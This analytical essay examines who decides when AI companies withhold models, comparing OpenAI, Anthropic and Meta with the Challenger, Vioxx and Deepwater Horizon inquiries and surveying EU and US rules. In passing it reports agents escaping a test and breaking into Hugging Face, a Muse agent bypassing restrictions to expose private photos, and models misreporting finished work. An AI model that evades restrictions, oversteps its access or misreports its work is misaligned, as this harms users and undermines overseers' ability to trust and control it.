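OpenAI's policy on raising concerns, published in October 2024, includes a hotline for anonymous reports. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, staff could anonymously report possible violations to the Responsible Scaling Officer. Complaints about the officer's own conduct were to go to at least one director. Anthropic also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements in ways that would discourage people from raising safety concerns publicly.

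These channels work best for someone who can point to a broken rule. But Anthropic's policy did not require it to withhold Mythos, and no written rule clearly required OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. A tester who wanted to withhold either model against his superiors' wishes could have reported only a disagreement. Protection from retaliation might have kept him in his job, but it could not have made anyone agree with him.

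Some people who raised objections at OpenAI have left or lost their positions. Jan Leike, who co-led its Superalignment team, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI had fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on the same team, that April. He said this was partly because of a security memo he had sent to directors. OpenAI said it fired him over a leak, not for raising concerns. His dismissal could make colleagues more careful about writing similar memos, even if they didn't know which account was true.

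### Who can remove the chief executive

At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the votes through founder's shares that carry ten votes each, so the directors can't remove him if he objects. Sam Altman has no comparable block of votes at OpenAI. Since OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, a nonprofit foundation has appointed the directors of the company that runs the business, although many of the same people sit on both boards. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust chooses some of the directors.

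Chief executives or their fellow founders also have a large say over who handles warnings. OpenAI's leadership appoints the members of the SAG. In October 2024 Anthropic made Jared Kaplan, one of its founders, its Responsible Scaling Officer. A founder can probably say no to another founder more easily than an ordinary employee could, but staff who take a warning to Kaplan are taking it to the company's top leadership.

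A founder who controls a company risks little by imposing restraint and equally little by dropping it. Zuckerberg could postpone a product for a year without fearing for his job, but nobody at Meta could make him do so.

### Meta's delay of Muse

On 15 September 2026 Zuckerberg wrote that Meta had delayed Muse "for several months to focus on safety and security". He added that Meta had not waited for competitors to do the same: "We just did it as part of our day-to-day work". ETV Bharat's Telugu report *AI భద్రత కోసమే 'Muse' లాంఛ్ వాయిదా* (2026) reproduces the post in English. Three days before the post, Amodei had called for the industry to slow down together, whereas Zuckerberg argued that each company could look after safety on its own.

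Muse is a personal agent that uses Meta's models to send emails, book travel and make payments, although ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) called it a model. According to Fortune (2026), Meta introduced its Muse Spark model in April. Reuters' *Mata's New AI Agent Can Access Others Apps To Send Emails* quotes Vishal Shah, a vice president for AI products, as saying that Meta postponed the agent that month to make it more secure. Meta therefore held back a product that uses its models while it released a model in the same family. This is close to withholding a model, because the danger came largely from what the agent could access, but it would be wrong to count it as a frontier model kept from the public.

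There is reasonable evidence that Meta did the security work. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) says that each agent runs on its own secure computer in the cloud. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) describes a separate system, Sentinel, that can allow an action, block it or ask the user first. Such a system would be hard to add in the last week before a launch.

But safety may not have been the only reason for the delay. Shah told Reuters that Muse had to meet minimum requirements for model performance as well as for safety, security and privacy. An agent launched in April would have run on a weaker model than Muse Spark 1.3, which Meta released six days before the actual launch. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, said in Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026) that the new model's improvements would help with personal agents.

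Meta had also delayed AI models because they weren't good enough. It put off its largest Llama model, Behemoth, in 2025 after engineers struggled to improve it, according to Investor.bg's *Meta отлага пускането на водещия си AI модел Behemoth*, a Bulgarian account of a Wall Street Journal report. The Decoder's *Meta delays its next AI model Avocado* reports that in March 2026 Meta postponed another model, Avocado, which trailed its competitors in reasoning, programming and writing. Given this record, Meta could well have had an unfinished product in April, though neither delay shows that Zuckerberg's account of Muse is false.

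Zuckerberg announced the delay himself, but his post contains little about who made the decision. He wrote "we", and Shah spoke of the company. The agent was the centerpiece of Zuckerberg's plans, so it could hardly have been delayed for five months without his consent. He may have ordered the delay, but it is equally possible that a security team told Shah the agent was unsafe and Zuckerberg did not object. His phrase about "day-to-day work" fits a routine product review better than an intervention by the founder, but he had a reason to make the delay sound routine because he was arguing that companies don't need outside pressure.

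Staff had reason to raise a warning. Muse is modeled on the open-source agent OpenClaw, and Summer Yue, a Meta employee, publicly described how an OpenClaw agent had deleted files from her computer, according to Axios. No report connects her experience with the delay.

An earlier episode suggests that Zuckerberg does sometimes intervene in safety decisions, but in the other direction. The Wall Street Journal's *Meta's 'digital companions' will talk sex with users* reported in April 2025 that employees in several departments had worried about sexual conversations between Meta's chatbots and minors. People familiar with the decisions told the newspaper that Zuckerberg had pushed for looser restrictions to make the bots more engaging. He may still have been more careful a year later with a product that could spend users' money.

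During launch week, employees testing Muse reported that it had uploaded sensitive information without permission, and that one agent had got around its restrictions and exposed someone's private iCloud photos. Meta launched it anyway. By November, Reuters had reviewed more than two dozen internal posts about unwanted actions, according to its article *Not a-Muse-d! As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent*. Many of the posts came from a group where staff report problems to the team that builds the agent. One man received bank balances that were not his, though Reuters could not establish whether they belonged to anyone. Meta called the examples "isolated incidents" and said many were things the model had made up, which the company had already dealt with.

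Meta's employees evidently felt able to report faults in writing, including some that were embarrassing to the company. The launch-week reports did not stop the launch. The team may have judged, sensibly, that every agent makes some mistakes and that it could fix these quickly. But executives can decide without their staff even when staff speak freely, and Edmondson's research on errors gives no reason to expect otherwise.

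### Cautious leaders, cautious staff and money

Safety-minded leaders may produce restraint by hiring people who would raise warnings under any leader, rather than by making warnings easy to raise. Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI to found Anthropic, and people worried about AI risk had an obvious reason to apply there. If Anthropic's testers object more often than Meta's, the reason may be who took the job more than how their chief executive behaves.

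The two explanations differ in what should happen when a leader leaves. If the leader's openness matters more, warnings should become rarer within weeks of a less welcoming successor's arrival. If hiring matters more, warnings should continue until the testers leave, perhaps years later. OpenAI's change of safety chief in July 2026 is weak evidence for either explanation. The company was still willing to hold back a model two months later, when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, but its agents had broken into Hugging Face that July, which would have made almost any successor cautious.

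Another possible explanation is money. A company with a comfortable lead loses little by waiting, and one about to sell shares to the public has good reason to avoid a scandal. In August 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing for expected stock market listings, so their decisions that month can be roughly compared. On 14 August Anthropic said that its most capable models needed no pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Four days later OpenAI announced its training pause. Axios called this "a bit of a script flip", since Anthropic had traditionally been the more cautious company in public.

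Alarming evidence explains why the two companies acted differently better than culture or money does. OpenAI had a model close to its own Critical threshold and agents that had escaped from a test, while Anthropic had neither. The companies shared a motive, so it doesn't explain the difference, and their leaders' reputations would have led people to expect the opposite. However, this comparison relies on public statements made over four days, and Anthropic had disclosed pauses of its own by the end of the month.

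A company's commercial position may matter more for how long it waits. Freedman, of the nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that how long such efforts last would depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify alignment internally. Meta held Muse back for about five months, while Anthropic kept Mythos-class models from the public for two. Yet Zuckerberg has opposed an industry-wide slowdown, and Amodei has campaigned for one. If safety was the main reason for Meta's delay, a leader's views on AI risk are a poor guide to his company's restraint. If Meta spent much of that time making the agent work, it may have given up very little by waiting.

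## Inquiries into stop decisions in other industries

Outsiders have never seen OpenAI's file on why it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra or Anthropic's file on why it kept Mythos from the public. Investigators have seen comparable files in other industries, usually because people had died. In January 1986 NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger although engineers had advised against it. In September 2004 the drug company Merck took its painkiller Vioxx off the market after selling it for more than five years. In April 2010 the crew of the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig kept working after a test had gone wrong.

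### The night before the Challenger launch

Morton Thiokol, a contractor in Utah, made the shuttle's booster rockets, whose joints were sealed with rubber O-rings. Thiokol answered to managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, who answered to Arnold Aldrich, the head of the shuttle program. Aldrich answered to Jesse Moore at NASA headquarters. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* traces, often to the quarter-hour, how an objection moved up this chain and where it stopped.

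On the afternoon of 27 January, Thiokol's engineers learned that the temperature at launch the next morning would be about 26°F. The coldest O-rings on any earlier flight had been at 53°F, and on that flight soot had leaked past a seal. The engineers raised this in a telephone conference at 5:45 p.m. Florida time. Judson Lovingood, a deputy manager at Marshall, heard a recommendation to delay and suggested alerting Aldrich. His superior, Stanley Reinartz, heard only questions that needed to be looked into. Reinartz later confirmed to the Commission that the decision not to escalate the matter was his.

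A larger conference began at 8:45 p.m. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, recommended against launching with the O-rings below 53°F. George Hardy of Marshall said he was appalled but would not recommend a launch over the contractor's objection. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, complained that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, and that the rule might ground the shuttle until April. When asked to quantify his concern, Roger Boisjoly, an engineer who worked on the seals, couldn't. Someone else pointed out that a seal had also leaked on a flight at 75°F.

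After Hardy's remark, Thiokol could probably have stopped the launch by repeating its advice. Instead, one of its managers asked for five minutes off the line, and the break lasted about 30. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch, and by Boisjoly's account no other engineer spoke for or against it. Jerald Mason, the senior vice president, then said a management decision was necessary and asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, agreed among themselves to recommend the launch. When the call resumed at about 11 p.m., Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke up.

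Lund told the Commission that Thiokol normally had to show that it was ready to fly, but that evening "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready". The default had changed from waiting to launching, though nobody had rewritten a rule. The same could happen at an AI company whose framework requires approval before release, if the people in the meeting start by asking the testers to prove that the model is dangerous.

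At about 11:30 p.m. Mulloy and Reinartz telephoned Aldrich to discuss the ships that would recover the boosters. They did not mention the O-rings, because Mulloy considered the issue one for his own level and thought Thiokol and Marshall had resolved it. At 5 a.m. they told Marshall's director, William Lucas, that Thiokol had raised a concern and settled it. Lucas saw the signed fax recommending launch and believed the position was unanimous. He said the "reporting chain" did not require him to tell the officials in charge of the launch, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Procedures Flawed, Panel Says*. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, and all seven people aboard died.

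Moore, Aldrich, the launch director and the director of the Kennedy Space Center all testified that they had not known of Thiokol's objection. The Commission concluded that they would very probably not have launched if they had known all the facts, and that Thiokol's managers had reversed themselves "to accommodate a major customer". The launch director said he would have waited for 53°F, but he said this after the accident, when it was hard to give any other answer.

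The officials with formal authority over the Challenger launch never considered whether the booster's O-rings would seal in the cold. A few managers below them effectively decided that question, Reinartz because he could keep it from Aldrich and the four at Thiokol because NASA was waiting for their answer. The readiness certificates and the final fax show no sign of an argument.

### Mistake or misconduct

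The sociologist Diane Vaughan thought the Commission had described managers who knowingly broke rules to keep to a schedule. In her book *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she contradicted the Commission "in both fact and interpretation" and concluded that the accident came from a mistake, not misconduct. She called the process that led to it the normalization of deviance, in which people depart from a safety standard, nothing bad happens, and they come to consider the departure normal.

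Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* describes how this worked with the O-rings. Engineers found damage after a flight, looked for the cause and applied a fix, such as a heat-resistant putty. Because the shuttle kept returning, NASA came to treat the damage as an acceptable risk. Aldrich testified that the booster managers had stopped classifying O-ring erosion as an anomaly. NASA tracked anomalies from flight to flight, so the change kept erosion out of one of the systems meant to alert him.

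Some of Boisjoly's testimony supports Vaughan. The main chart he used that night to argue against launching also listed Thiokol's reasons for continuing to fly, and he called one of them his "comfort basis" for flying in normal conditions. He had accepted the flaw within limits and objected when NASA proposed to launch outside them. To the managers, this may have looked like one more argument about a problem that everyone had agreed to accept.

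The two explanations overlap more than Vaughan's summary suggests. The Rogers Commission wrote that NASA and Thiokol failed to recognize the faulty joint as a problem, then failed to fix it, and finally treated it as acceptable. But the explanations imply different remedies. If the Commission is right that the main failure was communication, a direct line from Boisjoly to Moore would probably have saved the crew. If Vaughan is right, Moore might have launched anyway, because he would have heard a concern about a familiar flaw with no numbers to support it. The Commission also found that Mulloy had waived a formal launch constraint on the O-rings before six consecutive flights without Moore or Aldrich knowing. That was bad communication, but it is also what one would expect if Mulloy no longer found the damage remarkable.

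An AI company could drift in the same way if it judges each model mainly against the one before. Suppose some fault, such as misreporting finished work, becomes 10% more common with each release, and the company considers a 10% increase tolerable. After five releases the fault would be 61% more common, although each increase had seemed tolerable. GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI shelved, and GPT-6.2 Astra, which it released, both reported their work less accurately than GPT-6 Astra in some tests, but two models don't establish a drift. To find out whether there was one, an investigator would need the scores for many releases and the arguments over them. Vaughan had to go back years before the launch, and she told Times Higher Education's *Risk in the rules* that she could do this because so many documents had survived.

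### One week at Merck

Merck sold Vioxx for arthritis and other pain, and marketed it as easier on the stomach than competing drugs. In 2000 it began a trial called APPROVe to test whether Vioxx also prevented colon polyps. About 2,600 patients took either the drug or a placebo, and neither they nor their doctors knew which. A safety monitoring board of outside physicians and scientists could compare the two groups during the trial.

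The board's comparison eventually showed a difference. By the time the trial stopped, 45 of 1,287 patients on Vioxx (3.5%) had suffered a heart attack or similar event, against 25 of 1,299 on the placebo (1.9%), according to the Los Angeles Times (2004). The FDA, the American drug regulator, said the trial had not ended sooner because the results for the first 18 months showed no increased risk.

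Merck's executives then acted within days. Raymond Gilmartin, the chief executive, told CNN (2004) that on 23 September 2004 the company learned of the board's recommendation to end the trial. At a Senate Finance Committee hearing that November, he said the head of Merck's laboratories had briefed him on 24 September. He said Merck told the FDA on 27 September that it would withdraw the drug, met officials the next day, and announced the withdrawal on 30 September.

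The safety board could recommend ending the trial, but it had no say over whether Merck kept selling Vioxx. Gilmartin testified that Merck believed it could have kept the drug on the market with a new label. The executives therefore made the decision to withdraw it themselves, although they would have had no reason to do so that week without the board's warning. That warning came from outside the company's hierarchy, so the decision was neither purely top-down nor purely bottom-up.

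Because the board was external, the warning did not depend on whether anyone at Merck felt safe speaking up. No employee had to decide whether to annoy a superior, and no middle manager could soften the result. Outsiders also saw the comparison before the company did, because the trial kept Merck's staff from knowing which treatment each patient was taking. At AI companies, by contrast, internal testers normally see the results first, and outside evaluators see what the company gives them.

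### Eight years of earlier warnings

The withdrawal looks much slower if measured from 1996. Gurkirpal Singh, a physician who testified to the Senate Finance Committee, pointed to an internal memo from that year and said Merck had been fully aware then of a possible trade-off between stomach safety and heart attacks. Gilmartin replied that nobody had a theory in 1996 that Vioxx might harm the heart. In his view, those discussions reflected a belief that older painkillers protected it.

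They disagreed more sharply about VIGOR, a trial of some 8,000 patients that compared a high dose of Vioxx with another painkiller, naproxen. Patients on Vioxx had about five times as many heart attacks. Merck learned the preliminary results in March 2000 and concluded that naproxen was protecting the heart, because naproxen acts somewhat like aspirin and two trials in patients with memory problems or Alzheimer's had shown no difference between Vioxx and a placebo. Bruce Psaty, another medical witness, did not find the explanation credible. Merck had estimated that going without an aspirin-like effect would raise the risk by 33%, and naproxen's effect seemed weaker than aspirin's, so it could explain only a small part of the fivefold difference.

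Sandra Kweder of the FDA testified that Merck had acted responsibly throughout and that the APPROVe data were the first to show a difference between Vioxx and a placebo. She conceded that adding the VIGOR results to the label, which happened in 2002, took far longer than the usual few months.

Safety boards don't guarantee an early stop either. According to Psaty, VIGOR's board had the results in December 1999, three months before Merck says it learned of them. A board can also only consider harms that the trial detects. Psaty complained that Merck's early studies were short and small and left out patients at high risk, which made harm to the heart hard to find. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group similarly influences which harms testers can find when it approves the threat models they work from.

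David Graham, an FDA safety reviewer, objected to the standard of proof. He told the senators that regulators who wait for 95% certainty that a drug is harmful protect the drug rather than the patients. This is close to Lund's complaint about the burden of proof. Merck acted in a week once a placebo trial had settled the question, but for four and a half years before that it had attributed an alarming result to another cause. OpenAI's announcement about Astra's cyber capabilities similarly came within days of the test results. The timing shows how quickly executives responded to the final finding, but not whether anyone had raised a weaker version of it months before.

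### The review that Merck paid for

After the withdrawal, Merck's board set up a committee of six outside directors, which hired John Martin, a former federal judge who worked at the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton. Merck published his report in September 2006, after a 20-month investigation. The company said that Martin did not endorse everything its employees had done but had found that senior management acted with integrity. FDAnews' *Vioxx Report Clears Merck of Ignoring Risks, but Slams "Poor Judgment"* put more weight on his criticisms, including his criticism of public statements that played down the danger.

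Critics questioned the report's independence because Merck had paid for it. Jay Gould, a securities lawyer with no part in the litigation, said in the Los Angeles Times' *Merck-Funded Study Backs It on Vioxx Issue* that the conclusion "cannot possibly be surprising", because law firms are not paid to be impartial. Diane Farsetta, who put the cost at $21 million, relayed a New York Times reporter's remark that the report read like a defense brief. A partner on the investigation told Claims Journal (2006) that nobody had directly asked team members about conflicts of interest with Merck, since professional ethics required them to raise any themselves. Martin cited the report's length as evidence of its independence, which is not very convincing. The documents Merck released with the report are a better defense, because critics could check his conclusions against them.

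The directors had mainly wanted to know whether senior people knowingly put patients at risk. An investigator can find that they did not without establishing who argued for a heart study, who opposed one, and who won. OpenAI commissioned a comparable review from the law firm WilmerHale after its directors dismissed Altman in 2023. It published only a summary, so outsiders have little means of testing the firm's conclusions.

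### Stop authority that nobody used

On 20 April 2010, gas from a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico reached the Deepwater Horizon, a rig BP was leasing from the drilling company Transocean, and exploded. Eleven workers died. Everyone aboard formally had the authority to stop a job they thought unsafe, but nobody used it to stop the operation that led to the blowout.

The crew had a clear opportunity to stop that evening. Before replacing heavy drilling mud with lighter seawater, they lowered the pressure in the well to check that the cement at the bottom was holding back oil and gas. If it was, the pressure in the drill pipe should have stayed at zero after they bled it off. Instead it kept rising, at one point to 1,400 pounds per square inch. President Obama's national commission found that someone proposed a harmless cause, a "bladder effect", which experts later rejected. The crew and BP's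 supervisors on the rig then repeated the test on a second pipe, saw no flow, and declared the well sound while the pressure in the drill pipe was still 1,400 pounds per square inch.

The main reason nobody stopped the job seems to be that the people in charge of the test had persuaded themselves that it had succeeded. The rig's crew had the power to stop work but did not recognize the danger, whereas Boisjoly was sure of the danger but could not halt the launch. The commission found no standard procedure for running or interpreting this test in federal rules or written industry protocols. Information that might have led workers to stop the job was also scattered among companies. The cement contractor, Halliburton, had laboratory results suggesting that its mixture might be unstable, and the commission found no sign that it had clearly alerted BP.

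Fear may have contributed. In a survey Transocean had commissioned a few weeks earlier, 46% of the crew members who took part felt that some of their colleagues feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations. The survey recorded what people thought about others, so it can't explain why any one man kept quiet on a given evening. The well was also weeks behind schedule and far over budget, and the commission noted that many of the decisions that increased the risk had saved time.

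OpenAI's 30-minute rule for security alerts is better designed than the rig's stop authority in that staff don't need to be convinced of a danger before they act. Under such a rule, an unexplained 1,400 pounds of pressure should have halted the work, but the crew believed they had an explanation. A tired team eager to continue its training run could also clear an alert with an unchecked theory, unless someone outside the team has to accept the theory first.

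### The records and their equivalents at AI companies

Investigators could reconstruct these decisions because several kinds of record survived. The table compares them with what AI companies are publicly known to keep.

| Record | What investigators learned from it | Known equivalent at an AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Thiokol's charts and signed fax | It advised against launching, then reversed itself within hours | OpenAI commits to documenting its advisory group's decision and reasoning; no public promise to keep earlier drafts |
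| NASA's readiness-review papers | The concern about the O-rings had not reached the top | OpenAI's Capabilities and Safeguards Reports; Anthropic's write-ups for its Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Merck's trial data and the safety board's notice | When the company learned of the harm | Dated test results; no external safety board of this kind |
| Merck's memos and emails | What its scientists discussed before the drug was on sale | Probably kept; a few of OpenAI's came out in *Musk v. OpenAI* |
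| The rig's pressure data, sent to shore as it worked | What the crew could see when it carried on | Logs of training runs and agents' actions, with gaps that outside evaluators found at OpenAI |
| Testimony | What people said in unrecorded conversations | *Musk v. OpenAI*, but nothing on who withheld a model |

The documents were most useful where they contradicted a witness. Mulloy told the Rogers Commission that everyone at NASA had known about the O-ring problem and that it was in the flight readiness record. The Commission searched several inches of paper from the reviews for that flight and found no mention of the problem.

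Even in the best-documented case, the crucial half hour went unrecorded. Thiokol had muted the line, so the private discussion is known only from the memories of the people in the room, who disagreed about some of it. Boisjoly thought NASA's comments had put the managers under heavy pressure, while Mason said they had made little difference to him. Boisjoly's account is better known, partly because Lund did not dispute the remark about the hats when the chairman questioned him in public. An AI company that keeps its advisory group's final recommendation but no record of the discussion would have the same gap in its records.

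Some records become public only because somebody sues. KFF Health News' *Many Vioxx Studies Were Written by Merck Employees, Paid Consultants* reports that researchers examined about 250 court documents from the Vioxx litigation and found that Merck's employees or paid consultants had written many of the early studies of the drug. The Los Angeles Times' *Former Merck CEO Denies Hiding Vioxx Safety Data* reports that Gilmartin had to spend a day on the witness stand in 2006 because a patient who had had a heart attack sued Merck. A customer who never received GPT-6.1 Astra has no comparable injury to sue over.

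### Why the comparison is limited

Merck needed FDA approval to sell a drug, and the agency already held much of the trial data when the dispute began. A federal agency also regulated offshore drilling, though the commission judged it badly outmatched by the industry. NASA had no comparable outside regulator for the shuttle, but it was a public body, and the president could appoint a commission to examine its papers. No American agency routinely approves AI models before release, so much of the evidence about a contested decision may exist only inside the company.

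The three industries also had more settled ways of measuring danger. Everyone at Merck agreed that a heart attack was a harm, and a safety board could count the heart attacks in each group. There is no such agreement on how much deception in a test makes a model unfit for release. Even so, the industries' measures failed at the decisive moments. NASA had no temperature limit for the O-rings, and the rig's crew had no standard for reading its test. If executives asked a tester to quantify a new kind of risk the day before a launch, the tester would be in much the same position as Boisjoly.

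Inquiries also follow disasters, which makes them a poor guide to how often warnings succeed. Investigators of an explosion will nearly always find someone who was worried beforehand. They seldom check how many people were equally worried before flights that landed safely, or how many launches an informal warning prevented. On 27 January 1986, about ten hours before Thiokol's managers left the call, NASA had cancelled that day's launch because of crosswinds. The Rogers Commission mentions this stop only briefly and does not examine who first proposed it or whether anyone argued against it.

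## Evidence that would tell the paths apart, and who could obtain it

At the invented company, three possible histories end in the same notice about stronger safeguards. Someone with the company's files could probably work out which history was true from a few facts, mostly dates and the names of offices. Publishing such facts wouldn't help anyone build or misuse a model, yet OpenAI and Anthropic have published hardly any facts of this kind.

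### Observations on which the paths differ

| Observation | Top-down decision | Committee decision | Bottom-up decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| First written recommendation to withhold, against the date executives took up the question | Executives come first, and a recommendation follows or never exists | The recommendation arrives on the committee's usual schedule, and executives then take it up | A tester's recommendation comes first, perhaps with several reminders before executives respond |
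| Overrides | Executives reject advice, including advice to release | Executives rarely reject advice in either direction | Executives reject the committee's advice after someone below objects |
| Committee stops something leaders wanted | Almost never | Sometimes | Leaders give way, but to particular people |
| People change | Decisions shift with the chief executive | Decisions shift with the committee's members | Decisions shift when particular specialists leave |
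| Later careers of objectors | Depend on whether they shared the chief executive's view | Little affected, because objecting is routine | Most stay and keep their influence, or such warnings soon stop |

For a single decision, the best evidence is whether someone recommended withholding the model in writing before or after an executive first discussed withholding it in a message or meeting. A test report doesn't count as a recommendation, because testers write one for every model. An investigator would also need to check calendars and phone records, because the order can look wrong from documents alone. For example, an executive might phone the lead tester on Monday to ask for a memo, receive it on Tuesday, and first write about the model on Thursday. Without the phone record, the memo would seem to have come first.

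Leadership's overrides of safety recommendations take longer to interpret. OpenAI could count how often its leadership has rejected a recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), but it would need to count rejected recommendations to release separately from rejected recommendations to withhold. If leadership had rejected five recommendations to release and none to withhold, the extra caution would have come from leadership. The numbers will also be small. Even if leadership normally rejected one in five recommendations, it would accept 12 in a row about 7% of the time.

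We can judge a committee's strength only when it advises against something that leaders want, so one clear case of this would be more informative than a dozen unanimous approvals. Evidence from before the advice, such as a booked venue or a signed customer contract, can show what the leaders wanted. OpenAI had planned an October launch for GPT-6.1 Astra, so that case would qualify if the SAG advised against the launch while the leaders still wanted it.

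Changes of personnel provide a rough experiment, but they often coincide with other events, as OpenAI's change of safety chief did with the Hugging Face attack. SAG members serve one-year terms that end on dates unrelated to any model, so their rotation allows a cleaner comparison. If the group's advice became much stricter after a rotation while the chief executive stayed the same, its members evidently mattered. If the advice didn't change, the members may have mattered little, or the chief executive may have appointed similar people.

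The careers of objectors are weak evidence about any one decision, since people change jobs for many reasons. A comparison between testers who opposed launches and colleagues in similar jobs who didn't would be better evidence. It should also include product managers who opposed a delay, because a company that punishes only those managers is teaching its staff to be cautious.

After the reported breakup of OpenAI's Preparedness team, TNW suggested the simpler test of whether the company announces its next pause or somebody else discovers it. This would be a good test of OpenAI's openness, but it wouldn't tell the three paths apart, because an executive, a committee or a persistent tester could each have caused a pause that the company announces.

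### A worked example

We can combine such facts with Bayes' rule. We assign each path a starting probability, multiply it by the likelihood of the new fact if that path were the true one, and rescale the results to add up to 100%. The likelihoods below are invented and listed in the order top-down, committee, bottom-up.

Someone who knows nothing about the case might give each path a probability of one third. Suppose investigators then find a memo in which the testing team recommended withholding the model, dated before any executive took up the question. If the probability of such a memo is 0.1 in a top-down decision, 0.3 in a committee decision and 0.7 in a bottom-up one, the new probabilities of the three paths are 9%, 27% and 64%. Because the starting probabilities were equal, each new one is the memo's probability on that path divided by the sum of all three, 1.1.

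Next, the investigators learn that the committee had found the release acceptable. The likelihood of this finding is 0.5 if the decision was top-down, because an executive who had already decided to withhold the model might do so whatever the committee found. It is only 0.05 if the committee made the decision, because the committee would have had to reverse itself later. It is 0.3 if the decision was bottom-up, because testers sometimes escalate a concern after a committee dismisses it, but may also do so before the committee has met.

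| Evidence so far | Top-down | Committee | Bottom-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| The team's memo came first | 9% | 27% | 64% |
| The committee found release acceptable | 18% | 5% | 76% |
| The chief executive announced the decision | 18% | 5% | 76% |

The chief executive's announcement doesn't help show who decided, because chief executives announce most decisions of this size, whoever made them. Its likelihood is 0.9 in all three cases, so their relative probabilities stay the same. The same applies to "we decided", which a press office would write in any of the three cases. An unusual statement, such as a chief executive writing "I overruled my committee", would almost settle the matter, because she would have no reason to write it after a committee decision.

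The initial probabilities matter less than one might expect. Someone who began 60% sure that the decision was top-down, with 20% for each of the two alternatives, would end at 40% for top-down and at 4% and 56% for the alternatives.

Anticipated reactions weaken the inference more. If the testers knew that the chief executive wanted a reason to wait, they might well have written the memo before she raised the subject. The likelihood of an early memo in a top-down decision could then be 0.5 instead of 0.1. The probabilities would be 33%, 20% and 47% after the memo, and 53%, 3% and 44% after the committee's finding, so the same two documents would now favor a top-down decision.

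But the committee would probably have known the chief executive's views too, which would have made it less likely to find the release acceptable. Lowering that likelihood from 0.5 to 0.2 gives probabilities of 31%, 5% and 65%. The likelihoods of facts that share a cause, such as a leader's well-known opinion, can't be multiplied as though the facts were independent. An investigator would therefore need to know what the chief executive had told her staff in the preceding months, and whether the testers had unrecorded doubts about other models.

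### What the EU can ask for

The European Union comes closest to requiring companies to record how they decide. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), written for developers of general-purpose AI models, requires signatories to give the EU's AI Office a Model Report. The report must describe how the company decided to proceed with developing, selling or using the model, and whether outside evaluators influenced the decision. If the AI Office agrees, a company may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late, but it must supply this part without delay.

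The report must reach the AI Office by the time a model goes on the market, so a company that withholds a model never has to explain who chose to. Withholding can still comply with the code, because the European Commission lists keeping a model off the market among the steps a company must take, as necessary, when the risks are unacceptable. A signatory in OpenAI's position would have to describe how it decided to release GPT-6.2 Astra, but not how it decided to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. The rule is less clear for limited releases. If giving selected partners a model such as Mythos Preview counts as placing it on the market, the report should at least explain how the developer decided to give them access.

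The code also requires companies to assign responsibility for risk at every level. A company can satisfy this by, among other things, putting a board committee in charge of oversight and having an executive who doesn't also run research or product development monitor risk management. The AI Office would then know who has formal authority. It could learn something about real authority from the code's examples of a healthy risk culture, which include anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns, and evidence that the company acts on reports from its internal channels. These would help the AI Office interpret a lack of objections, which is difficult, but a company may use other indicators.

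Signing the Code of Practice is voluntary, and a developer can show in other ways that it complies with the underlying law. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission's powers to request information, access models and order recalls were to begin on 2 August 2026. The Commission could presumably use these powers to ask a company about a model the company had withheld, though the public might never see the answer.

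### American state laws

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, bars developers from using contracts or internal rules to silence "covered employees". Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) describes these as employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risks of critical safety incidents. The testers in the invented case would qualify. A sales director who saw the chief executive withhold a model that the committee had cleared probably wouldn't, although he could give strong evidence of a top-down decision. In *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, Luskin (2025) welcomes the secure reporting channel and the protection for people who complain internally, but argues that the protections fall short.

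Covered employees can also sue over retaliation, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini notes. Such a lawsuit could produce evidence of what happened to someone who objected, along with emails from before and after the objection. But only people who suffered for objecting would have grounds to sue, so these lawsuits wouldn't cover testers whose warnings were welcomed.

The California Legislature's *SB 53* does cover some models that never go on sale. It requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. It also exempts these summaries, incident reports and reports by covered employees from the state's public records law. State officials could therefore learn that a company considered a model dangerous while its engineers were using it, but a journalist couldn't obtain the summary through a records request.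 The summary also need not identify who decided to keep the model inside the company.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, would help less. Cooley (2026), another law firm, describes the act's registration-style disclosures and notes that neither New York nor California requires independent audits. New York's law has no whistleblower provisions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Registration may give officials a contact, but that person may have had no part in deciding whether to withhold a model.

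Illinois goes further with SB 315, enacted in 2026. According to LegiScan's summary in *IL SB0315* (2026), the bill requires large developers to publish a framework that covers internal governance and the risks of using models internally, among other subjects. They must also pay for an annual independent audit of their compliance. The audRequirement starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The auditor will also assess the company's internal controls and, Wilson Sonsini notes, must receive all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents.

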